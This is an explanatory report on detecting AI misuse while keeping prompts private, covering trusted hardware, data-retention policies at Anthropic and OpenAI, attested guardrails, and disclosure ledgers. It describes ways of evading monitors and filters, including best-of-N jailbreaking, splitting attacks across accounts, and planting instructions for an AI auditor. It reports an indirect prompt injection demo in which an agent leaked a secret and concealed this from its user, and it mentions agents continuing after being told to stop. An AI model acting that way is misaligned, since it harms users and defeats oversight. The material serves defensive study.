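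Prespecified logs work well for predictable problems, such as a full disk, a slow GPU or a rising error rate, but are much less useful for faults nobody anticipated. To learn more about such a fault, an engineer has to add a new log entry, get it reviewed, deploy the changed software and wait for the fault to happen again. By then, the contents of the machine's memory from the original failure are gone. A fault that depends on one unusual prompt may never recur in testing, because nobody outside the machine knows what the prompt was.

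### Interactive work without raw data

Bing and colleagues propose INTCC, a system that gives people some interactive access without letting them see the sensitive data. It divides the protected area into a controller and a runtime. The engineer works in the controller, which runs ordinary tools such as Python but contains no sensitive data. The data stays in the runtime, and users can check the runtime's software by remote attestation.

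1. The engineer calls a function on what looks like a normal data object. In fact the object is a stand-in that holds only a random reference number.
2. The controller sends the command and the reference to the runtime, which finds the real data and performs the operation.
3. The runtime labels the result with one of five sensitivity levels. By default, a result inherits the highest level among its inputs.
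4. If the result has the lowest level, the runtime returns the actual value. Otherwise, the engineer gets only another reference.

Only functions approved in advance can lower a label, such as one that removes names and other identifying details from text or one that adds random noise to a statistic. The runtime also keeps a record of every operation and puts a hash of that record into the hardware's signed attestation report. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the record obeys the rules but keeps the record itself secret. This lets an auditor check that the engineer followed the data owner's policy without learning what the engineer was working on.

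In one test, an engineer needed to choose a maximum text length for training on private documents. The system reported that 90 per cent of the documents were shorter than 1,556 tokens. The true figure was 1,539, but either figure leads to the same choice of 2,048 tokens. The system blocked every attempt in the team's tests to print, save or transmit protected data directly.

The slowdown relative to an ordinary TEE was modest. Short fine-tuning jobs on a model with 6.9 billion weights slowed by about 4.5 per cent. Longer jobs slowed by under 1 per cent on models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, and by up to 2.5 per cent on smaller ones. Data analysis slowed by between 6 and 17 per cent. Each proof takes about nine seconds however long the job runs, so short jobs slow down most in percentage terms. The delay would be tiresome for an engineer who wanted a proof after every few commands.

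It is unclear how much this would help with a failing language model. Bing and colleagues give debugging as one of their reasons for building INTCC, but they tested only fine-tuning and data analysis. Its protections also remove details that debugging often requires. For example, a noisy average can show that memory use is rising, but not which prompt caused a crash. Some private information could still get out, because the function that removes identifying details missed about 4 per cent of them in testing. INTCC also doesn't stop leaks through timing or competition for shared resources.

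### What better engineering could recover

Developers can solve most of the problems with probes through money and engineering work. They can pay for the extra GPU, make room for a second-stage classifier and automate much of the work of approving new versions. Many software faults are also manageable. If engineers can reproduce a fault with invented prompts on an unsealed machine, they can study it there with every tool they have.

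Keeping prompts private makes it harder to check whether a monitor is right, and more money can't fix this because someone eventually has to read what the monitor flagged. Alfano and colleagues inspected passages from harmful conversations that an AI judge had labelled harmless but their probe had flagged. Many looked harmful, so the probe had apparently caught things the judge missed. If those conversations had been sealed, the flags would have looked like false alarms, and the team might have trained the next version to ignore them.

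Developers also need real conversations to improve their probes. More than half of the conversations used to train Reflection's probe came from deployment. At the stricter setting, the probe detected 92 per cent of harmful synthetic conversations but only 73 per cent of harmful ones from deployment. A provider that can't read its traffic can still count how often its probe fires, but it can't collect the attacks the probe missed. It could ask customers to share the relevant data. That might work for crashes, which customers want fixed, but a customer who is misusing the model has no reason to cooperate.

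## Detecting misuse when the provider does not read or keep prompts

Even without sealed hardware, a provider may have no past traffic to search for misuse. Under zero data retention, it promises business customers not to store their prompts and responses after processing a request. Its servers still handle readable text, so automated filters can check each request as it arrives. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that such filters were no longer enough for their strongest models. Anthropic began storing the conversations, while OpenAI continued to offer zero retention and built a system that looks for patterns in records that the customer stores.

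### Why one request is not enough

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, which Axios quoted. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither conversation alone would justify blocking the person, because defenders ask such questions every day, but together they may point to a planned attack.

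Weak evidence of this kind can add up quickly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds that a given user is planning an attack start at 1 to 100,000, and attackers are twice as likely as innocent users to ask each question in a series. If the questions are independent of one another, then

odds that the user is an attacker after n questions = 2ⁿ ÷ 100,000.

The odds of an attack are only 1 to 50,000 after one question, but rise to about 10 to 1 after twenty. In practice, the evidence builds up more slowly, because an innocent user who asks one question about remote access will probably ask several more. A filter that assesses each request separately can't combine this evidence.

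Not keeping prompts mostly limits the detection of misuse spread across separate conversations. Language models keep no memory from one request to the next, so a customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. A filter that checks a single request can therefore often check everything that led up to it, but not what the same person asked earlier in a separate conversation or from another account.

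Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same forbidden request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. A filter may block nearly all of these attempts without linking them. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where the pattern appears only across many requests. Stolen login credentials are another problem, because a thief's requests may look suspicious only when compared with the account owner's normal use. OpenAI adds that, even without a malicious user, an AI agent may drift away from its instructions over a long task and keep acting after the user has told it to stop.

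Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. How much it must retain depends on the attack. A count of blocked requests per account would expose someone who sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt, while revealing almost nothing about the conversations. But it would not detect an attack spread across twenty questions that no filter blocked. To connect those questions, the system needs the text itself or a fairly detailed summary. Text is also more useful when a developer learns of a new kind of attack, because staff or software can search last month's conversations for it, whereas a count covers only what the old filter was designed to detect.

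### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule that it keeps prompts and responses from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the models subject to the rule as those whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic does not train on the retained business data without explicit permission.

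The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero retention, including those that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When customers use the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with that cloud company. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic's less capable models remain available on the old terms.

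Automated systems scan the stored conversations. Anthropic says none of its staff can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled procedure, for example when the automated systems flag possible harm. A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

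In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Customers did object, and some, reportedly including Nvidia and Booz Allen Hamilton, restricted their use of Anthropic's models.

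Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the complaints, though most of the companies it consulted understood the security argument. A business that lets another supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and extend its audits. Banks, law firms and drug companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and under those rules even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is unauthorised.

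In early September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a way round these objections that entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what happened.

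Customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could store the data itself and still let reviewers at Anthropic look at flagged material. Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, though the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer. Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, which helped design the scheme, was among those who welcomed it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

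Data retention is still the default requirement, and it applies to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company designated as Covered Models on 9 November. Some headlines suggested that the rule had gone, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the company as backing away from it. The Stack reported more accurately that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with true zero retention for their own internal applications, but only for a limited time while they move to the new scheme, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer. A bank can now keep the records out of Anthropic's hands, but once the transition ends, it can't use these models without keeping records.

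### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI also keeps business data by default. According to its developer documentation, it normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers need approval for zero data retention, and those who get it become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material, and people review these images. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. Automated filters scan everything while the model runs. As the consultancy Convective points out in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the promise that OpenAI's personnel cannot review the content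 still allows software to process it.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and, according to Convective, began introducing it on 22 September. The steps below, for a customer with zero data retention, come from OpenAI's announcement and Convective's description of the implementation guide.

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. It must configure the storage so that nothing deletes the safety records before 30 days have passed.
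2. OpenAI's existing filters check each interaction separately. A filter may refer an interaction for further review, and a sampling policy selects some others.
3. The system encrypts the prompt and response from each selected interaction and writes them to the customer's storage, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the record. If the customer has switched on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt it.
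4. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns. They work on the customers' actual content, wherever it is stored.
5. When they identify a risk, OpenAI receives an alert that gives the category of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI uses its limited signal to decide whether to take action. Its staff do not gain access to the conversations, even after a flag.
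7. The customer investigates with its own records. If it wants to appeal, explain legitimate work or help with an inquiry into confirmed abuse, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material.

The customer therefore ends up with a 30-day archive of selected conversations. Convective calls this a careful design but doubts that most compliance teams imagine it when they read "zero retention".

The system can connect only the records that enter the archive. If an attacker's twenty questions all look innocent, the filters may refer none of them, and the archive will hold only those picked by sampling. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI randomly sampled 5 per cent of interactions. The archive would then have about a 26 per cent chance of holding at least two of the twenty questions, the minimum the system needs to notice any connection. OpenAI can improve those odds by having its filters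 refer mildly suspicious requests as well as dangerous ones, or by sampling some accounts more heavily, but either change would put more of the customer's ordinary work in the archive. Anthropic's "rolling window of traffic" sounds broader. If so, it would catch more patterns but require storing more traffic.

OpenAI's August announcement also described an option, then in development, to store the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's current documentation lists a service called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly Eyes Off. It keeps conversations in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. The documentation refers customers to a technical white paper for details.

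OpenAI can require private retention by making a particular model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It can also impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep conversations that its filters flag, and its staff may read them. OpenAI notifies the customer in writing before taking either measure.

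### Where the two policies now stand

Anthropic now offers much the same division of labour as OpenAI, in which the supplier holds the alert and the customer holds the case. The companies did differ in August, when Axios presented them as diverging and CBINEWS quoted Gogia as saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to leave the case with the customer. The table sets out the main arrangements, leaving aside the exceptions for illegal images and Anthropic's temporary zero-retention offer.

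| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses are kept | Can the developer's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for business customers using its API | OpenAI's logs, normally up to 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage, 30 days, selected interactions only | Only if the customer shares them |
| OpenAI, private retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
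| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged interactions | Yes |
| Anthropic, default for its most capable models | Anthropic or its cloud partner, at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, through a controlled procedure |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option on | Customer's cloud account | No review by Anthropic staff required |

The companies' remaining differences are more about defaults and exceptions than principle. Neither now proposes to run its strongest models for long without any record of what customers asked, and both are willing to let trusted customers hold that record.

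How well either system works is much harder to judge, because OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's September one contain no detection rates, false-alarm rates or results from test attacks. The probe research from Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI reports all three. Detection across sessions is more difficult to measure, since a test needs realistic campaigns that last for days or weeks, mixed in with realistic innocent work. But without such figures, a customer can't tell how much protection it gets in return for accepting a 30-day archive.

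Customers also need a reason to believe that OpenAI's staff cannot read the text while automated systems examine it. The systems need the text unencrypted, and holding the storage keys does not by itself protect it during processing. Attested hardware could protect it, and OpenAI uses such hardware for its separate Private Inference pilot. Tetali argues that technical guarantees of this kind are stronger and easier to audit than policy alone. In its August announcement of Private Safety Processing, however, OpenAI names no component whose software a customer could check by attestation. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible, since security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation, and sees verification as the difficult part.

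### The danger of keeping conversations

Anything a developer stores can be stolen. If one supplier held thirty days of conversations from many large companies, it would hold source code, legal strategy and unpublished research. To reduce the risk, Anthropic limits access, keeps the retention period short and lets eligible customers use their own encryption keys. These measures work best against a curious employee. The access log is less useful against an intruder who avoids the approved route. Anthropic keeps conversations beyond 30 days only if its systems have flagged them, and those may be among the most sensitive.

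A court can also demand stored conversations or forbid their deletion. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, for whom it had nothing to preserve. Anthropic's policy explicitly exempts data that the law requires it to keep, so Anthropic normally follows its 30-day limit but can't guarantee it.

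Moving the records to the customer reduces the developer's exposure to court demands and theft, but shifts some of that exposure to the customer. A court can demand the records from the bank instead. A thief can attack the bank's cloud account, though a successful theft would expose one company's conversations rather than those of hundreds. Large banks may guard their own data as well as Anthropic would, but a small software company with a badly configured storage account probably won't, and it may be less safe than it was when its supplier kept no records.

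Anthropic's best argument for accepting these risks is that zero retention also causes harm. If thieves steal a company's credentials and use them to attack someone else, the company may want a record of what the thieves did as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic says it has already seen such thefts, along with fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks. A count of the cases that its stored data helped to uncover would support the policy better than a list of threats, but the announcement doesn't include one.

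### Acting on a category and a severity

In the earlier example, an employee splits an attack on a water company into twenty innocent-looking questions. If Private Safety Processing connects them, OpenAI might learn only that a customer's traffic contains a severe cybersecurity risk. It can't read the questions to see whether the employee was attacking the water company or testing its defences under contract. It also can't search for similar text to find the same method elsewhere.

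False alarms are likely to be common even if the detector is good, because real attackers are rare. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. It would correctly flag 90 accounts and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than nine flags in ten would be false. A reviewer who can read the conversations can sort most of these out, but one who sees only a category and a severity must either ask the customer or treat legitimate users, such as a bank's penetration testers, as attackers. Anthropic concedes that human review adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, even as automated review improves.

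OpenAI replies that the customer can do this work. Customers receive the full alert, know their own staff and projects, and can share evidence with OpenAI if they disagree with its decision. This seems right for most alerts at an established company. A hospital can quickly find out whether an unusual request came from a researcher or from someone using a stolen password, and it has good reason to do so. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that such systems might also make it easier for hospitals and financial firms to adopt AI.

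To appeal, a customer whom OpenAI has wrongly penalised may have to hand over the conversations it bought zero retention to protect. A law firm might not be free to do so, because the information belongs to its client. The firm could describe the work in general terms, but OpenAI would then have to trust that description. Tetali's talk lists appeals and incidents among the challenges that privacy-preserving safeguards still face.

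The arrangement is weakest when the customer is the suspect, because the customer controls the storage and could delete the records, refuse to share them or send only the harmless ones. OpenAI's rules forbid early deletion, and its index would presumably show that a record had existed, so a missing record could be grounds for suspicion. OpenAI can then block the account, but it would still have no evidence of what the customer had done. This matters if the attack is already under way and the water company needs a warning.

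Safety Retention lets OpenAI obtain readable evidence, but only from conversations that take place after it has notified the customer. A guilty customer would stop or move to another supplier. That may be enough to prevent further misuse of OpenAI's model, but it does little to help an investigation. Gogia aptly describes Private Safety Processing as a way to detect misuse while preserving privacy, and neither he nor OpenAI presents it as a forensic record. He says zero retention moves the burden of forensic work without removing it.

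How much this matters depends on who gets the service. Both companies restrict zero retention to customers they consider eligible, and a large bank is unlikely to run a hacking campaign through its own corporate account. The risk is greater when a business sells the public a product built on these models, because the developer doesn't know who is typing the prompts, and often the business doesn't either. Anthropic already allows some products built on Claude to extend its temporary zero-retention offer to their own eligible business customers. A sensible policy would make the privacy of the records depend partly on how well the customer knows its users.

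Attackers who work through several customers are harder to detect. Someone with stolen credentials from ten companies can leave a tenth of the evidence in each company's storage. If the records were stored centrally, an automated system could detect the same unusual questions coming from all ten. With separate stores, it would have to read across the records of companies that may be competitors and that chose separate storage to keep their data apart. Both developers say their systems look across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether this includes comparing different customers' accounts. If it doesn't, customer-held records leave a gap in detection that Anthropic's original policy would have covered.

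## Putting the monitor inside the attested software

When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, it gave customers no way to check by attestation that only software would read their conversations. Attested monitoring would provide one by running the oversight code inside the TEE, where the hardware's measurement covers it. Outsiders could then confirm which monitor is running and what it can send out, without being able to read the conversations. Attested monitoring is meant to let a regulator both learn what happened and check whether the monitoring report is true, which *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, treats as two separate tasks, monitoring and verification.

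Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes a simple version already on the market. Tinfoil runs openly available models in TEEs. In its chat product, safeguard models inside the TEE check responses against part of the company's usage policy. When they find a violation, Tinfoil receives a flag and the conversation's ID, which it attaches to the user's account. It doesn't receive the text or the category of the violation, so it learns less from a flag than OpenAI learns from its alerts. Tinfoil does not monitor requests made through its API.

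### The case for overseeing the process

Gloria Z sets out the general argument in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). The essay came out of a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

Like Tetali, Gloria Z doubts that anyone has to read users' chats to prevent misuse, because rules can apply to the process instead of the data. The software in the TEE must pass every request through access checks, safety filters and audit logging, and the hardware must attest that exactly this software is running. An auditor then examines the program and the attestation without needing the conversations.

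The essay sketches each part:

- **Access checks.** The software could admit a request only if it carries a signature from an authorisation service, or a zero-knowledge proof of age from an outside identity checker. Neither the provider nor the auditor has to connect a person's identity with what that person typed.
- **Filters.** Every input goes through classifiers. Flagged material goes to a second private AI system, which makes the moderation decision under privacy rules of its own.
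- **Logging.** The software records metadata and computing resources for each run. At regular intervals it adds a summary to a transparency log, an append-only record in which later tampering is detectable.

If the employee in the earlier example asked such a system for help attacking the water company, the filter could block the request even though the developer's staff could not read it. A regulator could use attestation to confirm that the running software included the filter, and a civil liberties group could use the same attestation to confirm that the developer was not copying everyone's chats. Gloria Z points out that auditors could also check a government's own AI systems for surveillance this way.

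An auditor's check is almost the same as the one a private AI service already performs for each user. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how, for WhatsApp's AI features, the app compares the server's measurements with a third party's ledger of accepted code before it sends anything. Gloria Z hopes that customers' demand for privacy will pay for much of the engineering that regulators would otherwise have to force on companies. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could adapt their existing infrastructure within two to three years to comply with a rule requiring inference in TEEs.

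Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more doubtful. In *Position*, they discuss cloud companies monitoring their customers for dangerous uses of AI. For customers who rent hardware and run their own models, or whose work is highly confidential, they think monitoring content might need advances in confidential computing. Even with those advances, they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Their doubt applies most strongly where the customer chooses the software, because a cloud company would have to persuade or compel its customers to run a filter, while a developer can build one into its own service.

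### What has to be true

The hardware's reports must be accurate, so every party has to trust the manufacturers that create and certify its signing keys. Gloria Z considers this the hardest assumption to accept when the parties are rival states.

The code must also do what the policy says, and attestation alone can't establish that it does. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a TEE runs code that outsiders can't inspect, and that code copies all of a user's data to another machine. The encryption would work perfectly but wouldn't prevent the copying.

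Auditors have to read the source, but Gloria Z also calls for the protected machine to contain little beyond the operating system's core, its startup program and the application, because a flaw in anything else could let the checks be switched off. Users also need protection against a provider that sends one person's requests to a machine that has been tampered with. The provider can't do this secretly if it has to publish every release in a transparency log.

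Finally, the measurement must cover every setting that affects behaviour. A filter that reads its threshold from an unmeasured file could be present but ineffective. When the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system, it found that an insider at Meta could have run unmeasured code under a valid attestation. Meta fixed the flaw. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that a TEE must either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. Gloria Z adds that a measured program may still never run. The software must therefore make the filter the only route to the model.

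### Proof that a filter ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of the idea in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They address the threat of a developer who advertises a guardrail (a filter on an AI agent's inputs, outputs or actions) but skips it or runs a weaker one.

A public program containing the guardrail starts in the TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program then loads the developer's agent as a secret input and handles every message to and from it. With each answer, the TEE signs a document containing the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can compute the expected measurement from the published source and compare it with the signed one, without seeing the agent's private instructions.

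The team simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed document or the text of the answer. The checks caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE added 34 per cent to response times on average, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The TEE machine cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary machine that would otherwise have sufficed, which cost about 1 cent.

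The guardrail performed much worse than the proof. On a set of toxic conversations, the open safety model Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and only 59 per cent of its alarms were correct. A user with a valid proof therefore knows that the guardrail ran, but can't assume that it caught unsafe content. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety.

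### Confine or declare

A monitor inside a TEE is of little use to a provider unless it can send information out, and whatever it sends reveals something about the user. The same problem arises when an AI agent searches the web or calls another company's service. If the TEE blocks all such traffic, the agent can do very little, but if it allows everything, the user loses the privacy the TEE was supposed to provide.

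In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) propose a rule called "confine or declare". User data stays inside the TEE by default. It may go to the provider or a third party only after the system has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read. User data includes anything derived from what the user typed, such as a summary, a search query or a diagnostic report. Encrypted answers sent back to the user and encrypted storage that only the TEE can read don't count as disclosures.

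Their system, CORDE, uses two TEEs, both run by the provider. The inference service runs the model and the agent, and the ledger service keeps the records, called declarations. The team considered sending each declaration straight to the user and waiting for an acknowledgement, but an agent would then have to stop work whenever its user went offline.

A disclosure goes through these steps:

1. The user's software checks both the inference service's measurement and the identity of the ledger to which that service is tied. Only then does it send a prompt.
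2. The inference service labels the prompt with the user's identity. Everything it computes from the prompt gets the same label.
3. When the agent wants to send something out, the service writes a declaration and submits it to the ledger.
4. The ledger adds the declaration to the user's numbered series of records and confirms that the entry is permanent.
5. The service sends exactly the declared contents to the declared recipient, once. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.
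6. Any reply from outside becomes labelled user data in its turn, so the agent can't pass it on without a new declaration.

The team calls the order of steps 4 and 5 "commit before disclosure". If the record came after the disclosure, a crash or a dishonest operator could let data out without leaving a trace.

CORDE enforces the order partly through the programming language Rust. User data and declared data have different types, and the functions that send data out accept only the declared type. An automatic checker also follows the agent's code into the libraries it calls and rejects anything that might write user data somewhere else. It examined 41,622 low-level statements in just under eight minutes.

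Users also have to know that they are seeing every record. When a user asks for the log, the user's software sends a fresh random number with the request. The ledger signs that number together with n, the position of the user's latest record. The software checks that it has a correctly signed record for every position from 1 to n. A missing record leaves a gap, and an old copy of the log fails because it doesn't include the new random number.

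A provider could still evade these checks by running two ledgers, one containing the declarations it wants to hide and another to show users. Both ledgers could run the approved software and pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by identifying each ledger with a pair of keys, which the ledger creates inside its TEE when it starts. The private key never leaves the TEE. The inference service accepts one ledger's public key and reports that key to the user before receiving any data. The user later checks the records against the same key, so records from another ledger fail the check.

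Saved conversations are kept encrypted in outside storage. A different copy of the inference service could otherwise bypass this protection by opening them while the user is away, so the ledger also holds the key to them and releases it only to copies that run the approved software and are tied to the same ledger.

### A secret and a café's opening hours

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an invented secret. A user gave an AI agent a confidential reference code, told it not to send the code to any outside service, and then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to send the code to another address and not mention it, an attack security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The agent sent the code and told the user only the opening hours.

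CORDE recorded the outgoing request before it left but didn't stop the leak. The user later discovered the leak from the request's exact contents in the log, which included the secret code next to an unfamiliar address. The "stated reason" in the record was only that the agent was executing an external tool the model had selected, which didn't help.

The user blacked out the code and reported the incident to the provider. The provider passed the report to a second AI agent inside the TEE. The agent read the saved conversation and wrote a short summary, which correctly traced the instruction to the web page rather than the user and left out the secret. CORDE declared this summary too before the provider received it, so the user could see exactly what the provider had learned.

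This allows some of the incident investigation that private prompts otherwise prevent. The provider got a diagnosis without reading the conversation, and the user didn't have to hand anything over. But this was one demonstration with one model, and the provider had told the investigating agent to sort the instructions by source and hide confidential values. Only the agent's compliance kept the secret out of the summary. If the agent had included it, the provider would have received the secret and the user would have found out afterwards.

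### The cost of a declaration

To measure the delay, Shiina and colleagues used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks with simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran the open model Qwen3-32B through 723 tasks on a protected H100 GPU, once with declarations and once without.

| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
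| Outside calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 13.28% | 13.28% |

The increase was 0.44 per cent. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, for a total of 0.8 seconds per task. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched declarations in the log, one for one.

Both runs took place inside a TEE, so the figure excludes the overhead of confidential computing. It is also small partly because the model was slow. If a faster model finished the same task in 15 seconds with as many outside calls, the declarations would add about 5 per cent, which would still be tolerable for most work. A three-machine ledger handled about 877 declarations per second, enough by the team's estimate for some 7,300 such tasks at once. A provider could also give different customers separate ledgers.

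### What CORDE leaves out

CORDE assumes that a provider won't cheat if users could notice. A provider could declare a message in a code that only it can read, and the log would record the unreadable text. Shiina and colleagues expect providers to avoid this because the evidence would remain for later scrutiny. That seems reasonable for a company that sells privacy, but less so if a government orders the company to use such a code or the company no longer cares about its reputation.

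Users also have to check the declarations. At more than 18 per task, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would collect over a thousand a week. Most people will never read them, although software could scan them for names, passwords or unfamiliar addresses. CORDE also doesn't limit the total amount of information that leaves. Shiina and colleagues point out that this total is also an open question for Private Safety Processing, which restricts each safety signal but could reveal more over repeated reviews.

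The more serious gap for misuse detection is that CORDE's software ties each computation to one user and rejects data from anyone else. It can read all of one user's saved conversations together, so a monitor built on it might connect the twenty innocent-looking questions about the water company if one employee asked them all. Such a monitor, which the team didn't test, would miss an attacker who spread the questions over several stolen accounts. The provider could compare any alerts it received about those accounts, but not questions that had triggered no alert.

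CORDE's disclosure rule also covers safety alerts, so the employee could read the exact contents of any alert about the attack, possibly before the provider acted on it. An innocent person who had set off a false alarm would welcome this, but an attacker could stop in time or keep rewording requests until the alerts ceased. The paper doesn't discuss delaying notice in such cases, and doing so would weaken the promise that users can see every disclosure.

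### Public code and secret filters

Publishing a filter's code lets everyone verify it, but often makes the filter easier to evade. Jin and colleagues' guardrail has to be open source for users to check it, so a malicious developer can study it and craft an agent that gets past it. A user who wants to misuse a model could also practise evading any published filter offline, where the provider can't see the failed attempts. Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy as well, since serving software may contain valuable techniques. Gloria Z asks whether such parts can stay private without undermining the audit, and answers both "perhaps yes" and "perhaps no".

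One hopeful solution is to publish the code and load the filter later as secret data, as a developer can do with a probe. If the filter is a trained model, its weights are only numbers that the public code multiplies and adds, so they can't open a network connection by themselves. Outsiders can read the code to confirm that the filter receives every request and can send out only a flag.

A strict limit on the output matters a great deal here because, even if Tinfoil's safeguards were secret, they could leak at most one bit per conversation through the flag. As with a probe loaded after launch, customers would still need to know which filter was running. Software can guard against a silent swap by checking a fingerprint of the filter's weights, as Tinfoil and CORDE both do for the models they serve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that little research has examined whether outsiders can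 reliably detect changes to input and output classifiers. A measured fingerprint would help by showing that the filter had changed, but it would not show whether the new one was better, worse or aimed at different people.

Gloria Z's "perhaps no" applies to the rest of the serving software, which is complicated enough that an auditor who can see only half of it may not be able to work out what the whole does. Shiina and colleagues allow a trusted third party to audit the code in place of the public. Users then rely on the auditor's competence and honesty, which is still better than relying on the provider alone.

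An AI auditor might reduce that dependence. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, puts a language model in a TEE and lets it read a company's private code. An outside party may ask it a fixed number of questions, and it can answer only true, false, unsure or error. The limit on leakage is simple to calculate:

maximum leak = number of questions × log₂(number of possible answers)

The answers to 40 questions, with four possible answers each, carry at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a program or reconstruct a 256-bit key. The auditor's own code is public and small. Rowstron, who works at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The system could distinguish the right codebase from a wrong one substituted as a test.

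A regulator might use such a system to check whether a secret program can send prompts to an undeclared address. Academic code is an easy test, though, because it wasn't written to fool anyone. Rowstron acknowledges that a dishonest company could plant instructions for the auditor in its files. The system can't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of what the auditor read, which could expose the trick later. The prototype also relied on an outside company's language model, so that company could see some of the private code. Rowstron expects protected GPUs to remove this weakness.

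*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes using an open-weight model as a neutral auditor between two sides that distrust each other. Each side can test an identical copy for as long as it likes, which should build confidence in the auditor. But a side that intends to cheat can also use its copy to practice fooling the auditor, so the conflict between openness and secrecy applies to the auditor too.

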